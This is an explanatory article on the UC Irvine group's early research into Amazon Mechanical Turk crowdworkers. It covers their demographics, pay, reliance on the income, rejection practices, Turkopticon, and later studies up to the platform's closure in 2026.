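# M. Six Silberman's early research on crowdworkers: who they were, how they worked and what researchers owed them

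## What was Mechanical Turk, and how did this research begin?

Amazon Mechanical Turk is an online market where people do small information tasks for pay, such as labelling a photograph, transcribing a recording, or checking whether two directory entries describe the same business. Amazon opened it in November 2005. Between 2008 and 2010, five researchers at the University of California, Irvine (Joel Ross, Lilly Irani, M. Six Silberman, Andrew Zaldivar and Bill Tomlinson) studied the people who did these tasks. The group surveyed workers about their incomes and their need for the money, and gathered their complaints. They also asked what the people who buy such work owe to the people who do it, a question that computing researchers had mostly ignored. Their paper on worker demographics became the group's best-known publication, and its authors later asked other researchers to stop citing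 it.

Crowdwork is paid work offered online in small pieces to anyone who qualifies. A requester is a person or organisation that posts tasks and pays for them. Workers do the tasks, and many of them call themselves Turkers. Mechanical Turk's name for a unit of work is a "Human Intelligence Task", or HIT.

### A tool for Amazon's own catalogue

Amazon first built the system for its own use. Vendors selling the same product through its catalogue often described it differently, so a customer's search could return several results for one product. Software caught only some of these duplicates. According to Silberman's doctoral dissertation, *Human-Centered Computing and the Future of Work* (2015), Amazon's engineers then set up a site where employees with spare time could pick out the duplicates by eye. This worked well enough that Amazon opened the site to outside workers and requesters, widened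 the range of tasks and added a way to pay people.

Silberman got the story from Sharon Chiarella, the Amazon vice-president in charge of Mechanical Turk, who told it at a meetup in Santa Monica in 2010. It is Amazon's own account, but the company has told it consistently. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, also traced the service to duplicate product pages in a 2007 newspaper interview, *Artificial Intelligence, With Help From the Humans*, which Chess Daily News reposted. In *Operating an employer reputation system*, Silberman and Irani cite an Amazon patent from the same year that treats the problem as one computers could not solve alone.

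Chiarella told the meetup that Amazon had wanted "an API to human judgment". An API, or application programming interface, is a set of commands that one program makes available to others. Through Mechanical Turk, a requester could buy more human work in the busy season and less afterwards, and pay only for what it used. By 2010 the Amazon division that ran it was also selling computing power and data storage on similar terms. Mechanical Turk's slogan, "artificial artificial intelligence", described a reversal of the usual roles of people and computers. Normally a person asks a computer to do something and the computer returns a result. AWS's *Announcing Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2005), the launch notice from Amazon's web services arm, proposed that a program should ask a person instead, and get the answer back in a form it could use directly.

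Mechanical Turk is named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing "automaton" with a human player concealed inside. Writing in ACM Queue in 2006, the Amazon developers Jeff Barr and Luis Felipe Cabrera openly compared their service to the original Turk, since both put a mechanical front on human intelligence.

In *What's Fair?*, a report on the group's dealings with workers and requesters, Silberman took the slogan seriously. Artificial intelligence had tried to make computers simulate people, while Mechanical Turk had people simulate a computer that simulated people. Silberman thought this differed from ordinary human intelligence in a practical way, because a requester who thinks of workers as computing components can set aside an employer's usual obligations, such as fair wages, tools and health care. No survey could settle this interpretation, but the interface gave it some support,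 since requesters saw each worker as a string of letters and numbers.

### One task, from posting to payment

At the same meetup, Chiarella mentioned trying some of Amazon's own catalogue tasks. One was to decide whether two shirts were the same. The shirts looked very alike, and Chiarella got "a lot of rejections". The task is a convenient example because every stage of the process is relevant to what happened. Most of the details below come from Silberman's dissertation, which describes the market as of early 2015; the basic sequence matches what the group described in 2010.

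The requester first writes a title and a short description, then sets a time limit, any qualifications a worker must have, and a price, which workers do not negotiate. In 2010 prices ran from one cent to a few dollars. A requester can type a single question into a web form, or write a program that posts 100,000 pairs of shirts through the API. Amazon charges its fee, 10% of the price for most tasks in early 2015, when the requester posts the task. Silberman pointed out in *Dynamics and governance of crowd work markets*, a talk from about 2013, that Amazon's cut is therefore the same whether or not the worker is paid.

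The task then appears in a list of HIT groups, ten to a page, which workers can sort by price, age or number of HITs available. Workers can preview a task before accepting it, though the preview sometimes shows nothing useful. Accepting the task starts a timer. The worker can then complete and submit the task, or "return" it if it turns out to be broken or longer than it looked. If time runs out first, the system records the task as abandoned.

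After a worker submits a task, the requester decides whether to approve it. Approval releases the payment, and the requester can add a bonus of any size. If the requester does nothing, the system automatically approves the work and pays for it after a delay the requester has chosen. The default and maximum delay is 30 days, but some busy requesters set it to a week, or even a day or two. A requester therefore cannot avoid paying by ignoring submitted work, although a worker may wait a month for a few cents.

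The requester could instead reject the work, which meant declining to pay for it. Silberman stressed in the talk that use and payment were separate decisions, so a requester could reject an answer and still keep and use it. Rejection was meant to stop people from submitting careless work to collect the fee, and Silberman thought it served that purpose fairly well. But requesters faced very few constraints on using it. Amazon's participation agreement required them to pay for work done to their "reasonable satisfaction", but didn't define the phrase. They had to enter an explanation for a rejection, but a single "X" was enough. Amazon declined to take any part in disputes.

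Often no person looked at the answers. For example, a requester who wanted tags for a large set of photographs might use a program that posted each photograph twice. If two workers gave the same tag, the program paid both. If they differed, it posted the photograph a third time, paid the two workers who agreed and rejected the other worker's answer. This method was cheap and probably worked for easy photographs, but it assumed that the minority answer was wrong, which is much less safe when the task involves two nearly identical shirts.

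A rejection cost the worker more than the price of the task because of the approval rate, the share of a worker's submitted tasks that requesters have accepted. Requesters used it to screen workers. As Ross, Irani and colleagues (2010), in *Who are the Crowdworkers?*, explain, a new HIT was by default open only to workers with a rate of at least 95%. The arithmetic is unforgiving. With 200 tasks submitted, ten rejections leave a worker at exactly 95%, and an eleventh shuts that worker out of every task whose requester has kept the default. The rate also counts tasks and ignores their value, so a bad afternoon on one-cent shirts can close off work that pays several dollars. (Amazon later made a different screen the default, a "Masters" qualification that it awarded by undisclosed criteria.)

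Workers had no equivalent information about requesters. A worker choosing between two requesters could not see how often either rejected work. In *Ethics and Tactics of Professional Crowdwork*, Silberman, Irani and Ross (2010) traced many of the workers' difficulties to this imbalance. Irani and Silberman tried to fill the gap with Turkopticon, a website and browser add-on where workers review requesters.

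Under Amazon's terms, the law offered workers little help. To use the site, they had to agree that they were independent contractors, not employees, which meant they had no guarantee of a minimum wage. A court would not necessarily accept that description. In 2012 Christopher Otey, a crowdworker in Oregon, sued CrowdFlower, a company that posted other firms' tasks on Mechanical Turk, arguing that it controlled the work so closely that the workers were employees in practice. By early 2015 the judge had rejected two proposed settlements and the case was still open.

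### What researchers believed about the workers

Panos Ipeirotis, a computer scientist at New York University, ran surveys on Mechanical Turk to check a view then in circulation, which he thought was a misconception, that the site was a virtual sweatshop where poor people in developing countries did tedious work for pennies. His *Mechanical Turk: The Demographics* (2008) gave the results of the first survey: 76% of respondents lived in the United States and 8% in India, with Britain and Canada well behind. Respondents' incomes followed the American distribution closely. Ipeirotis suggested that for many of them the tasks took the place of television.

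A second survey that November had similar results. Ross and colleagues, who later used both data sets, report 300 respondents in the first survey and 1,010 in the second, of whom only 5% were Indian. They describe the workers Ipeirotis surveyed as mostly American, young, well educated and more often female than male, with over 40% having incomes above $40,000 a year.

This was much better evidence than the sweatshop story had, but it came from people who had chosen to answer a survey that apparently paid one cent. The first survey's findings on motive were also mixed, since most respondents gave money as one of their reasons for working but very few gave it as the only one. Ipeirotis noted at the time that most workers were American partly because Amazon paid only into US bank accounts or in gift certificates. In *The New Demographics of Mechanical Turk* (March 2010), he reported that he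 had run a new survey because Amazon now paid Indian workers in rupees and the recession had left many households looking for cash.

In July 2008 a researcher at PARC, the California computing laboratory, presented work that used Mechanical Turk to test software on users. Several people in the audience asked who the workers were and whether they made a reasonable sample, which were sensible questions about the quality of the requester's data. PARC's *Mechanical Turk demographics* (2008) passed on Ipeirotis's survey in response.

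Most of the research had this slant. Silberman's dissertation sums up its aims as cost, speed and quality, and says the title of a 2008 paper by Rion Snow and colleagues, "Cheap and Fast—But is it Good?", expresses them best. Even studies of why people worked on the site tended to look for incentives that would get more out of them. Silberman, Irani and Ross attributed the slant to the fact that most researchers were requesters, and did not accuse them of bad faith. Their account calls for some caution because they wanted to change the field, but a later count supports it. In *Introduction*, the opening piece of a newsletter on crowdwork ethics, Silberman (2013) listed the published computing research that had discussed the subject. The list had five papers, and Silberman was an author of three.

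Silberman's dissertation describes employers and researchers defending low pay on roughly the grounds that the workers were comfortable Americans filling a spare evening, who didn't much need the money. The Irvine group tested this by asking workers in its surveys whether they relied on the income.

### The Irvine group and its papers

The Irvine work on pay and rejection started in October 2008, when Irani posted a HIT that asked workers for a haiku on any subject. Of the 49 workers who allowed the group to publish their poems, five wrote about the requester's power to withhold payment, which Irani and Silberman had already begun to wonder about. One of the five read: "Turking makes money / When they don't reject my work / Please pay me fairly". We can't tell from five poems how common this concern was, but these workers brought up pay unprompted. Irani and Silberman then posted a HIT that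 asked workers to draft a "Turkers' Bill of Rights", and the answers led them to build Turkopticon.

Ross ran the surveys as a separate effort. Ross and Tomlinson had written a working paper on the results by 2009, and Ipeirotis shared data from the two earlier surveys, which let the group follow the workforce over 20 months. Ross was first author of the resulting demographic paper and Silberman was a co-author, so its figures are the group's work.

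Silberman came to Irvine with a degree in applied mathematics from Columbia, completed a master's at Irvine in 2009, and worked mainly on environmental sustainability and computing. Silberman contributed to the crowdwork research mostly by talking to people. Besides helping to build and run Turkopticon, Silberman interviewed five workers over Skype, questioned requesters and Amazon staff at meetups, and occasionally did tasks on Mechanical Turk, earning about ten dollars in 16 months.

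This research produced four texts in 2010. *What's Fair?*, which Silberman wrote alone, is undated. It describes the Santa Monica meetup of March 2010 and cites a paper as forthcoming at that April's CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Silberman therefore probably wrote it between the two events, which would make it the earliest of the four. It is an informal report based on encounters he calls "intermittent" and "unsystematic". *Who are the Crowdworkers?*, by all five researchers, appeared that April at CHI in Atlanta, in alt.chi, the conference's track for less conventional work.

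On 25 July 2010 the group presented the workers' case to requesters at the Human Computation Workshop (HCOMP) in Washington, a small meeting for the research field that builds people's answers into computer programs. Their four-page paper, *Sellers' problems in human computation markets* (Silberman, Ross and colleagues, 2010), described the problems of people who sold their labour in these markets. (The dissertation's list of publications wrongly dates the paper to 2011.) Silberman later believed it was the first peer-reviewed account of workers' problems in that field. Zaldivar was not a co-author.

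Silberman, Irani and Ross published *Ethics and Tactics of Professional Crowdwork* in December 2010 in XRDS, a magazine for computing students. It covered much of the same evidence for readers who might soon be posting tasks themselves, and its subtitle stated the group's position that paid crowdworkers were too often treated like "an API call".

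## Who were the workers, and how many depended on the income?

Amazon kept workers' contact details confidential, so outside researchers could not draw a random sample. Like Ipeirotis, the Irvine group posted its survey on Mechanical Turk as a paid task. Workers followed a link to a web questionnaire, then pasted a confirmation code back into the site to collect ten cents. The median completion time was about two minutes. The group turned off the default approval-rate filter so that workers with poor records could also answer. It did not use trick questions to catch careless respondents, since it could not check anyone's age or country anyway.

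*Who are the Crowdworkers?* combines Ipeirotis's two samples, from March and November 2008, with four of the group's own, from February (878 people), May (512), August (578) and November 2009 (733). The surveys used different methods. Ipeirotis paid respondents one cent. The February sample pooled three week-long surveys, each paying more than the last, the May survey closed after a few days, when it reached a set number of respondents, and the last two stayed open for a week. The questions also changed, so there are no country figures for February 2009 and no incomes for May. Ross and colleagues defended the comparison by saying that the same trends appear, less steeply, in their last three surveys, which used nearly the same method. Those three surveys are the firmest evidence, though they cover only six months.

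### A more Indian workforce

Between November 2008 and November 2009, the Indian share of respondents rose from 5% to 36%, and the average age of all respondents fell from 32.9 to 31.6. The share of women fell from 60% to 52%, although the group did not date the 60% figure. The share of respondents with an annual income below $10,000 rose from one in ten in late 2008 to nearly a third a year later. In November 2009, 41% of respondents had a bachelor's degree and another 18% had a graduate degree.

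Ross and colleagues attributed the changes in age, gender and income to more Indian workers joining, rather than to changes among the American workers. Indian workers were younger, poorer and more often male than American ones, so the averages shifted as their numbers grew.

In November 2009, women made up 63% of American respondents and 34% of Indian ones. If those percentages had stayed fixed and all workers had come from these two countries, an increase in India's share of the workforce from 5% to 36% would have lowered the female share from about 62% (0.95 × 63 + 0.05 × 34) to about 53%. That is almost exactly the fall the group reported, so the change in nationality alone could have produced it.

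But the share of men among American respondents did change, rising from 28% to 37% in the same year. The starting figure of 60% women is also puzzling. If 72% of the Americans were women in November 2008, and most respondents were American, the overall figure should have been nearer 70%, which is what Ipeirotis later gave for the early surveys. From that starting point, the fall in the share of women is about twice as large, and the growth in Indian workers explains between half and most of it, depending on which year's gender ratios one holds fixed.

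The explanation works better for age. The same calculation predicts a fall of nearly three years in the average age. The actual fall was smaller because the American respondents were getting older (from 33.6 to 35.4). For income, the explanation accounts for much of the change but perhaps not all. Ipeirotis found in February 2010 that just over 55% of Indian workers had household incomes under $10,000. At that rate, the Indian influx would have raised the share below $10,000 from 10% to about 25%, which is short of a third.

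The two research groups reported different national splits for February 2010. *Ethics and Tactics of Professional Crowdwork* reports that 46% of respondents were from India and 39% from the United States. For the same month Ipeirotis, in *Demographics of Mechanical Turk*, a working paper with 1,000 respondents, reported 46.8% American and 34% Indian. Both surveys sampled whoever chose to respond, and the hour of posting may have affected the results considerably. Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018), in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, later found that Americans made up about 45% of respondents at 10:00 UTC and about 90% at midnight. There is therefore little reason to trust either split to within ten percentage points, but both surveys show that Americans had lost the large majority they held in 2008.

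### About two dollars an hour

The group estimated average earnings at just under $2 an hour, a figure other researchers later misused. Respondents chose one range for the hours they spent on tasks each week and another for what they earned. For each respondent, the group divided the midpoint of the earnings range by the midpoint of the hours range.

For a worker who ticked "4 to 8 hours" and "$5 to $10", the midpoints are six hours and $7.50, or $1.25 an hour. The true figure could be anything from 63 cents ($5 for eight hours) to $2.50 ($10 for four). Over hundreds of respondents, such errors partly cancel out, provided people's true hours and earnings don't cluster at one end of the ranges. The estimate also relies on workers' memory. It used hours spent doing tasks, so it may leave out time spent looking for them. If it does, the effective wage (pay divided by all working time, paid or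 not) was lower than the estimate.

Average hourly pay was $1.67, $1.92 and $1.97 in three successive surveys. In November 2009 Americans averaged $2.30 and Indians $1.58. The group thought the gap might exist because some of the best-paid tasks were open only to workers in certain countries. The paper also puts Indian workers' pay at about 75% of the Indian minimum wage. That would make the minimum roughly $2.10 an hour, which looks far too high for India in 2009. The group cited no source for this figure and may have compared an hourly wage with a daily one.

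Most respondents worked only a few hours a week, but 18% consistently reported working more than 15. The group argued that Mechanical Turk was a part-time or even full-time job for these workers.

### Needing the money

The survey also asked whether workers needed their Mechanical Turk income "to make basic ends meet". About 27% of Indian respondents and 14% of Americans answered "sometimes" or "always", as did 18% of all respondents. Given India's share of the sample, roughly half of the respondents who relied on the money were Indian.

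The picture of the comfortable worker filling a spare evening therefore fit many people, but nearly one in five did not match it. That figure combines households that were short one month with households that depended on the site for their living. The share who worked long hours was also 18%, but the published results do not show that these were the same people. According to *Ethics and Tactics of Professional Crowdwork*, almost a third of Indian respondents reported relying on the income by February 2010, while the American figure had stayed at about 13% since May 2009.

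In a February 2009 survey, 91% of respondents mentioned money as a reason for doing the work, and 42% mentioned passing the time. These answers suggest that Turking was not mainly a hobby, but they don't show how many workers needed the money for essentials such as rent.

The article adds that Mechanical Turk was the "primary source of income" for 25% of Indian and 13% of American respondents in Ipeirotis's February 2010 survey. Those respondents had ticked an option for "primary" income purposes, which gave gas, bills, groceries and credit cards as examples. Someone who bought groceries with Turking money could reasonably tick it while earning most of their income elsewhere. On that reading, the question is a second measure of reliance, and its results are close to the group's own 27% and 14%.

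### Who did not answer?

The group knew it had a sampling problem, since its survey reached only people willing to answer surveys for ten cents. In November 2009, 54% of its respondents did surveys more often than any other kind of task. Ross and colleagues compared these survey regulars with the other respondents and found no significant difference in age, gender, education or employment, and only a slight one in income reliance. The regulars were, however, more likely to be American and had higher incomes. The group also argued that the pay should have attracted people who normally skipped surveys, because ten cents for two minutes comes to $3 an hour, 50% more than the average worker earned. It concluded that self-selection did not significantly drive its results.

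In the talk from about 2013, Silberman recalled that some workers had criticised the paper because the study paid too little to attract "professional" crowdworkers. These people spent tens of hours a week on the site, needed the money for basics, and had their own scripts and networks for catching well-paid tasks.

The group's defence does not really answer this objection. A worker with good tools might earn well above the average and so have no reason to take a survey that paid $3 an hour. Comparing survey regulars with other respondents doesn't help either, because everyone in the comparison had taken the survey. Silberman thought the survey probably underestimated reliance on the income, and that seems likely, though the objection gives no way to estimate by how much.

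A much larger survey later measured this kind of bias directly. From March 2015 to July 2017, Difallah and colleagues posted a five-cent demographic survey every 15 minutes and let each worker answer once every 30 days. They collected 84,511 responses from 39,461 people and used the repeat responses to estimate how readily different kinds of worker took part. They detected no effect of gender or household income, which is mildly reassuring about the earlier surveys. But the odds of taking part were 1.46 times higher for Indian workers, so the raw Indian share of 16% was too high. Difallah and colleagues estimated the true share at 10% to 14%. The higher Indian participation conflicts with the 2009 finding that survey regulars were more often American, and the direction of the bias in 2009 remains unknown.

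The same data can be used to estimate how many workers a survey can miss, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by marking one catch and counting the marked animals in the next. In April 2015, 2,812 workers answered the survey. In June, 2,828 did, and 593 of them (about 21%) had also answered in April. If all workers were equally likely to answer, the April group was about 21% of the workforce, which makes the whole workforce about 13,400.

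Workers were not equally likely to take the survey, though. Far more people answered only once than chance would predict, and a few answered many times. Those frequent respondents appear in both months, which increases the overlap and makes the workforce look too small. After allowing for this, Difallah and colleagues estimated that about 179,000 workers had been available at some point in the 28 months, and that nearly four in five of them never took the survey. Only about 2,450 were available at any one moment. Half the workers left within about 400 days, so even a perfect survey in 2009 would soon have been out of date.

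### Later measurements of pay and dependence

In 2012 Amazon restricted new accounts outside the United States, and the Indian share fell again. By late 2015 about 85% of workers were American and 15% Indian, according to figures used to plan a survey for the International Labour Organization (Berg, 2016, *Income security in the on-demand economy*). The remaining Indian workers had an average age of 31.9, compared with 26.4 in the group's last survey, and over 71% of them had worked on the site for more than three years.

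Berg surveyed 814 Mechanical Turk workers, admitting only those with an approval rate of 95% and at least 500 completed tasks. Pew Research Center's *Research in the Crowdsourcing Age, a Case Study*, from about the same time, covers only American workers, and 2,884 of them answered questions about their working habits and pay. Neither survey used a random sample, and both relied on what workers remembered.

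Researchers then began to log the work itself. In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2018), Hara, Adams and colleagues used a browser add-on to record when 2,676 volunteers accepted, submitted or gave up 3.8 million tasks. A follow-up by Hara, Milland and colleagues, *Worker demographics and earnings on amazon mechanical turk* (2019), combined work logs with a survey to compare countries. In *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021), Toxtli, Suri and Savage followed 100 workers for a week and also timed what they did between tasks.

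| Study | Period | Method | Hourly pay, US | Hourly pay, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | November 2009 | Survey | $2.30 mean | $1.58 mean |
| Berg | November–December 2015 | Survey of experienced workers | $5.55 mean, $4.65 median | $3.17 mean, $1.65 median |
| Pew Research Center | Published 2016 | Survey | 52% under $5 | Not covered |
| Hara and colleagues | September 2014–January 2017 | Task logs | $3.13 mean, $1.77 median (all countries) | – |
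| Hara and colleagues | Published 2019 | Task logs and survey | $3.01 mean | $1.41 mean |
| Toxtli and colleagues | Published 2021 | Task logs, one week | $2.83 median (all countries) | – |

Berg's figures probably differ from the logs partly because the studies covered different workers. Berg left out beginners. Hara and colleagues counted each worker once, however little that worker had done, and the median volunteer logged only about six hours. Only 4% of their workers averaged more than $7.25 an hour, the federal minimum wage. Judging by the logs, the Irvine group's rough method still seems to have given roughly correct results.

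The later studies also measured unpaid time, which the 2009 surveys had not. Berg's respondents, who included workers on a second platform, reported 18 unpaid minutes for every paid hour. Toxtli and colleagues found that unpaid activity took up 33% of workers' daily time and cut the median wage from $3.76 to $2.83. They chose definitions that would sooner understate unpaid time than overstate it, but their sample was only 100 workers, and 45 of them were in India, far above India's share of the workforce. Hara and colleagues report a larger effect, with the median wage falling from $3.18 to $1.77 when unpaid work is counted. But the higher figure is a median across stretches of work and the lower one is a median across workers, so the two are not strictly comparable.

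Dependence looks much higher in the later surveys. Crowdwork was the main source of income for 38% of the Americans and 49% of the Indians in Berg's sample, and a quarter of Pew's American respondents got all or most of their income from Mechanical Turk. These figures can't be read as a trend from the 14% and 27% of 2009, because the questions differ and Berg had screened out casual workers. That screening made Berg's respondents closer to the experienced workers whom the critics said the 2009 survey had missed. Many more of them depended on the work, which fits Silberman's view that the 2009 survey understated dependence.

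Some workers had few alternatives. Among Berg's American respondents, 12% had a lasting health condition that limited the paid work they could do, and 16% of the women and 5% of the men said they did crowdwork mainly because they could only work from home. Pew Research Center found that half of those who got most of their income from the site earned under $5 an hour, about the same share as among other workers, and that 61% of them lived in households with incomes under $40,000 a year.

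These figures are all historical, because Amazon closed Mechanical Turk permanently on 30 September 2026. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Amazon's Mechanical Turk service now on life support* that Amazon had stopped accepting new users by early July. The country figures from Difallah and colleagues end in July 2017, and the last of the pay studies came out in 2021. There seems to be no comparable survey of the people still working there at the end.

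The available evidence is testimony. Schlosser (2026), in *‘Losing a piece of my life’*, described nostalgia and anxiety on workers' forums as Mechanical Turk's closure approached. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, described turning to the site in 2015, after a serious illness made it necessary to work from home, and coming to rely on it as a full-time job. Kauffman rejected the argument that workers simply chose to accept low pay, writing that there had been "no meaningful choice".

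## What problems did workers face, and how did they deal with them?

The surveys covered who the workers were and what they earned. The Irvine group relied on workers' words to learn what went wrong in the work: the haiku, 67 published answers to the request for a "Turkers' Bill of Rights", the Skype interviews and many posts on workers' forums.

The Bill of Rights answers are the most informative. According to Silberman, 35 of the 67 raised unfair or arbitrary rejection and 26 raised slow payment. Fourteen asked for minimum or fairer pay, and eight complained that requesters or Amazon's staff did not answer messages. Three respondents liked the site as it was and thought its design suited independent contractors who had chosen the work.

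Irani and Silberman explain in *Turkopticon* (2013) that they deliberately asked workers a provocative question about rights because it drew stronger and more detailed answers. Such a question invites grievances, so the count of 35 out of 67 can't show what share of workers had lost pay unfairly, or how often. The 2013 paper says the 35 felt that requesters "regularly" rejected their work unfairly, but Silberman had earlier written only that they raised the concern, which is the safer reading. The interviewees had replied to posts that identified Silberman as one of Turkopticon's developers, so people who liked the tool were probably overrepresented.

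The material is better evidence of what kinds of problems existed, how they arose and what workers considered reasonable. Silberman and Irani report that Irani repeated the Bill of Rights survey in 2013 and got similar answers. Later researchers have mostly used the same kinds of sources. *Voices of Workers* (2022) describes recent studies of Turkers as relying largely on forum comments and surveys posted as HITs.

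### Eight problems and one mechanism

In a 2010 workshop paper, Silberman and colleagues reduced these problems to eight. Workers could not be sure of payment. Requesters rejected work for reasons that seemed arbitrary, and nobody had to answer for the rejections. Some tasks were fraudulent, and some had time limits too short to meet. Payment could take weeks, and requesters and Amazon's staff often ignored messages. Workers also bore the cost of other people's mistakes, and their pay was low.

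The cost of mistakes is the least obvious of these. One worker complained in *Ethics and Tactics of Professional Crowdwork* about tasks that asked for an item on sale at Amazon but showed a child's crayon drawing. The worker could guess and risk a rejection, or return the task, but requesters could also screen workers by how often they returned tasks. (By July 2026 Amazon was assuring workers, in Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*, that returned tasks did not affect their rating.)

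A newcomer posting as a4x401 tried some fraudulent tasks and had to repair a PC afterwards. In the same post, the newcomer claimed that requesters could avoid paying by leaving submitted work unreviewed, but the site automatically approved such work within 30 days. Complaints like this one are better evidence of what confused and angered workers than of how the site worked.

In the talk from about 2013, Silberman argued that every problem on the list except the time limits came, directly or indirectly, from requesters' power to reject work "without explanation, consequence, or a public record". For example, a requester could pay for a random half of the usable answers and keep the rest for free, and nothing in the system discouraged this. He believed most requesters intended to pay for usable work, but that the selfish few affected the whole market.

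The argument fits some of the problems better than others. Payment could take 30 days because requesters had that long to decide whether to reject work, and they could ignore messages because rejected workers had no way to penalize them for it. Low pay is harder to trace to rejection. Rejected work reduced the effective wage, and Ipeirotis, whom Silberman and Irani quote, argued in 2010 that requesters who could not tell good workers from bad ones paid everyone as if they were bad. But people in countries with very different living costs were also competing for the same tasks, which would have kept pay down under any rejection rule. Some frauds didn't depend on rejection either, since a requester could pay the few cents on time for a task that installed malware or collected personal details.

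### What ten rejections cost

Suppose a worker has 96 approvals from 100 submitted tasks, an approval rate of 96%, and a requester then rejects a batch of ten more. The worker's approval rate falls to 87% (96 of 110), below the default requirement of 95%. To get back to 95%, the worker needs 170 more approvals with no further rejections. At that threshold, each rejection takes 19 approvals to offset, so the worker's 14 rejections require 266 approvals, and the worker has only 96.

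If every task pays five cents, the batch directly cost the worker 50 cents. The worker then needs 170 tasks to recover, all from requesters who have lowered the default requirement, and each approval may take up to a month.

The same batch would have less effect on a worker with a long record. Someone with 9,600 approvals from 10,000 tasks would still be at 95.9% afterward. The rule therefore harms newcomers most, and they are also the least likely to know which requesters to avoid.

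Some batches were much larger. *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi, 2021) describes requesters who rejected work en masse when the results disappointed them, which lowered the scores of good and bad workers alike. In a petition with 1,000 signatures, *End the Harm of Mass Rejections*, Turkopticon asked Amazon to limit how many rejections could count against a worker when a requester rejected everything, and suggested ten a day. This limit would not have helped the worker in the example. But if the requester had rejected 200 of that worker's tasks in a day, the worker's score would have been 87% with the limit and 32% without it.

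### Warnings and scripts

Workers could do little about a rejection afterwards, so they mostly tried to avoid bad requesters. On the forum Turker Nation, an administrator known as spamgirl posted a list of tasks to avoid, which *Ethics and Tactics of Professional Crowdwork* reproduces. The list included free trials, text messages, CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs) and requests for any personal information, even a ZIP code. It also included surveys, unless the requester had a smiley in the forum's "Hall of Fame/Shame". Workers who followed this advice would have skipped many honest academic surveys, which may be another reason the Irvine group's surveys missed some experienced workers.

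Workers also wrote scripts, small programs that change how a website looks or behaves in the browser. One script hid tasks from requesters the worker had blocked. Mechanical Turk did not preserve a worker's past tasks, so another script kept a record of them, which was useful at tax time. Workers also had a shared list of all requesters. By 2015, according to Silberman and Irani, a script called HIT Scraper could search the task list, filter it and format the results for a forum post. Some daily forum threads about current tasks drew over a thousand posts in 24 hours, and experienced workers considered the forums essential to earning a significant income.

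All of this took unpaid time. Hanrahan, Chen and colleagues later noted that even with the tools, workers still spent significant time looking for fair work.

### Turkopticon

Turkopticon showed workers' reviews of requesters in the task list. Irani and Silberman first planned a way to report requesters who systematically rejected good work, then decided that reviews of any requester would be more useful. They built Turkopticon as a Firefox add-on because a developer at Dolores Labs, a firm that handled tasks for other requesters, told them more than two-thirds of the workers in its data used Firefox.

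In the early version Silberman describes, a small arrow appeared beside each requester's name, red if the database held reviews of that requester and blue if it did not. Workers who pointed at a red arrow saw the requester's average scores for four qualities: communicativity (how well the requester responded to workers' concerns), generosity (how well the tasks paid for the time they took), fairness (how fairly the requester approved or rejected work) and promptness (how quickly the requester approved work and paid for it). A link led to the individual reviews.

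Irani and Silberman kept Turkopticon's four scores for requesters separate because workers disagreed about what mattered in a requester. Generosity was hard to rate because an Indian worker might consider $2 an hour generous and an American might not. The developers also planned to calculate effective wages, which required collecting data on how long tasks took. According to Turkopticon's FAQ, workers worried about this data collection, and the developers dropped the feature.

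Turkopticon needed reviews before workers would use it, so Dolores Labs paid workers to write the first 300 and linked to the site from its own tasks for about four months. The firm, which later became CrowdFlower, ended up with more low ratings on Turkopticon than any other requester. By late 2010 users had written over 7,000 reviews of over 3,000 requesters, an average of little more than two each, and *Ethics and Tactics of Professional Crowdwork* described the user base as still "very small". It had grown to about 20,000 people by the time of Silberman's talk. By January 2016 the site had 56,000 registered accounts, but only about 1,000 people posted a review in an average month.

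Nobody checked that reviewers had done the tasks, and some requesters reviewed themselves, but the ratings were still informative. In *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?*, Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2015) had a worker do tasks without knowing the requesters' reputations, and found that working only for the well-rated ones yielded 40% higher wages. Not everyone could have earned 40% more by installing the add-on, because good requesters had a limited number of tasks. In a second experiment, they also attracted work at twice the rate of badly rated ones.

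Silberman's verdict on Turkopticon was harsher. Irani and Silberman had hoped it would embarrass Amazon into building a proper reputation system that used Amazon's own data on rejections, but five years later Amazon had not done so. When someone at an event asked why, an Amazon executive replied that "the community handles the problems". Silberman compared this to a factory where the workers pay for machine repairs out of their own wages. Turkopticon made conditions a little less bad, which let them continue without Amazon having to take responsibility, and Silberman called it "a free input for Amazon". An email reproduced in Silberman's dissertation supports the comparison. In February 2015, Amazon's support staff suggested to a worker, Rochelle LaPlante, that signing up for Turkopticon was a way to communicate with other workers.

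Amazon probably would not have acted sooner without Turkopticon, though. In the same talk, Silberman said that Amazon had less room to change Mechanical Turk than it had seemed to have in 2008, and that the problems were not bad enough to make workers leave in large numbers. If he was right, Turkopticon saved Amazon some trouble but did not delay a fix.

### Could workers see requesters' records?

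Amazon eventually gave workers some information about requesters. In about 2013, workers still could not see how often a requester rejected work. Some years later, in Turkopticon's undated *Open Letter to Amazon Mturk*, workers described using requesters' approval ratings to choose tasks.

The letter also describes how little protection this gave them. A requester called AI Insights had a rating of 99%, so workers felt safe and quickly finished its batch of over 75,000 tasks. AI Insights then rejected all the work, and its rating fell to 5% the next day, too late to warn the people who had done it. Another requester's rating disappeared from the site. Requesters had 30 days to reverse a rejection, but nobody could make them.

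After 2019 workers turned Turkopticon into a non-profit organisation that also took complaints to Amazon. Kauffman, who became an organiser there in 2020, lists mass rejections among the problems it dealt with. At one meeting Amazon's managers pointed to existing guidance that requesters should reject work only when the worker had clearly made no effort. As of July 2026 Amazon advised workers who thought a rejection was mistaken to contact the requester, and its FAQ mentioned no appeal. Since Mechanical Turk closed that September, workers no longer have requester ratings to consult there.

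### Workers as computing parts

In *What's Fair?* Silberman used the idea of workers as computing components to explain why their complaints made so little impression on requesters. Silberman compared Mechanical Turk to a French strawberry auction studied by the sociologist Marie-France Garcia-Parpet. Growers in the region adopted standard packaging and labels so that buyers could judge strawberries without considering who had grown them. Workers' ID codes had a similar effect.

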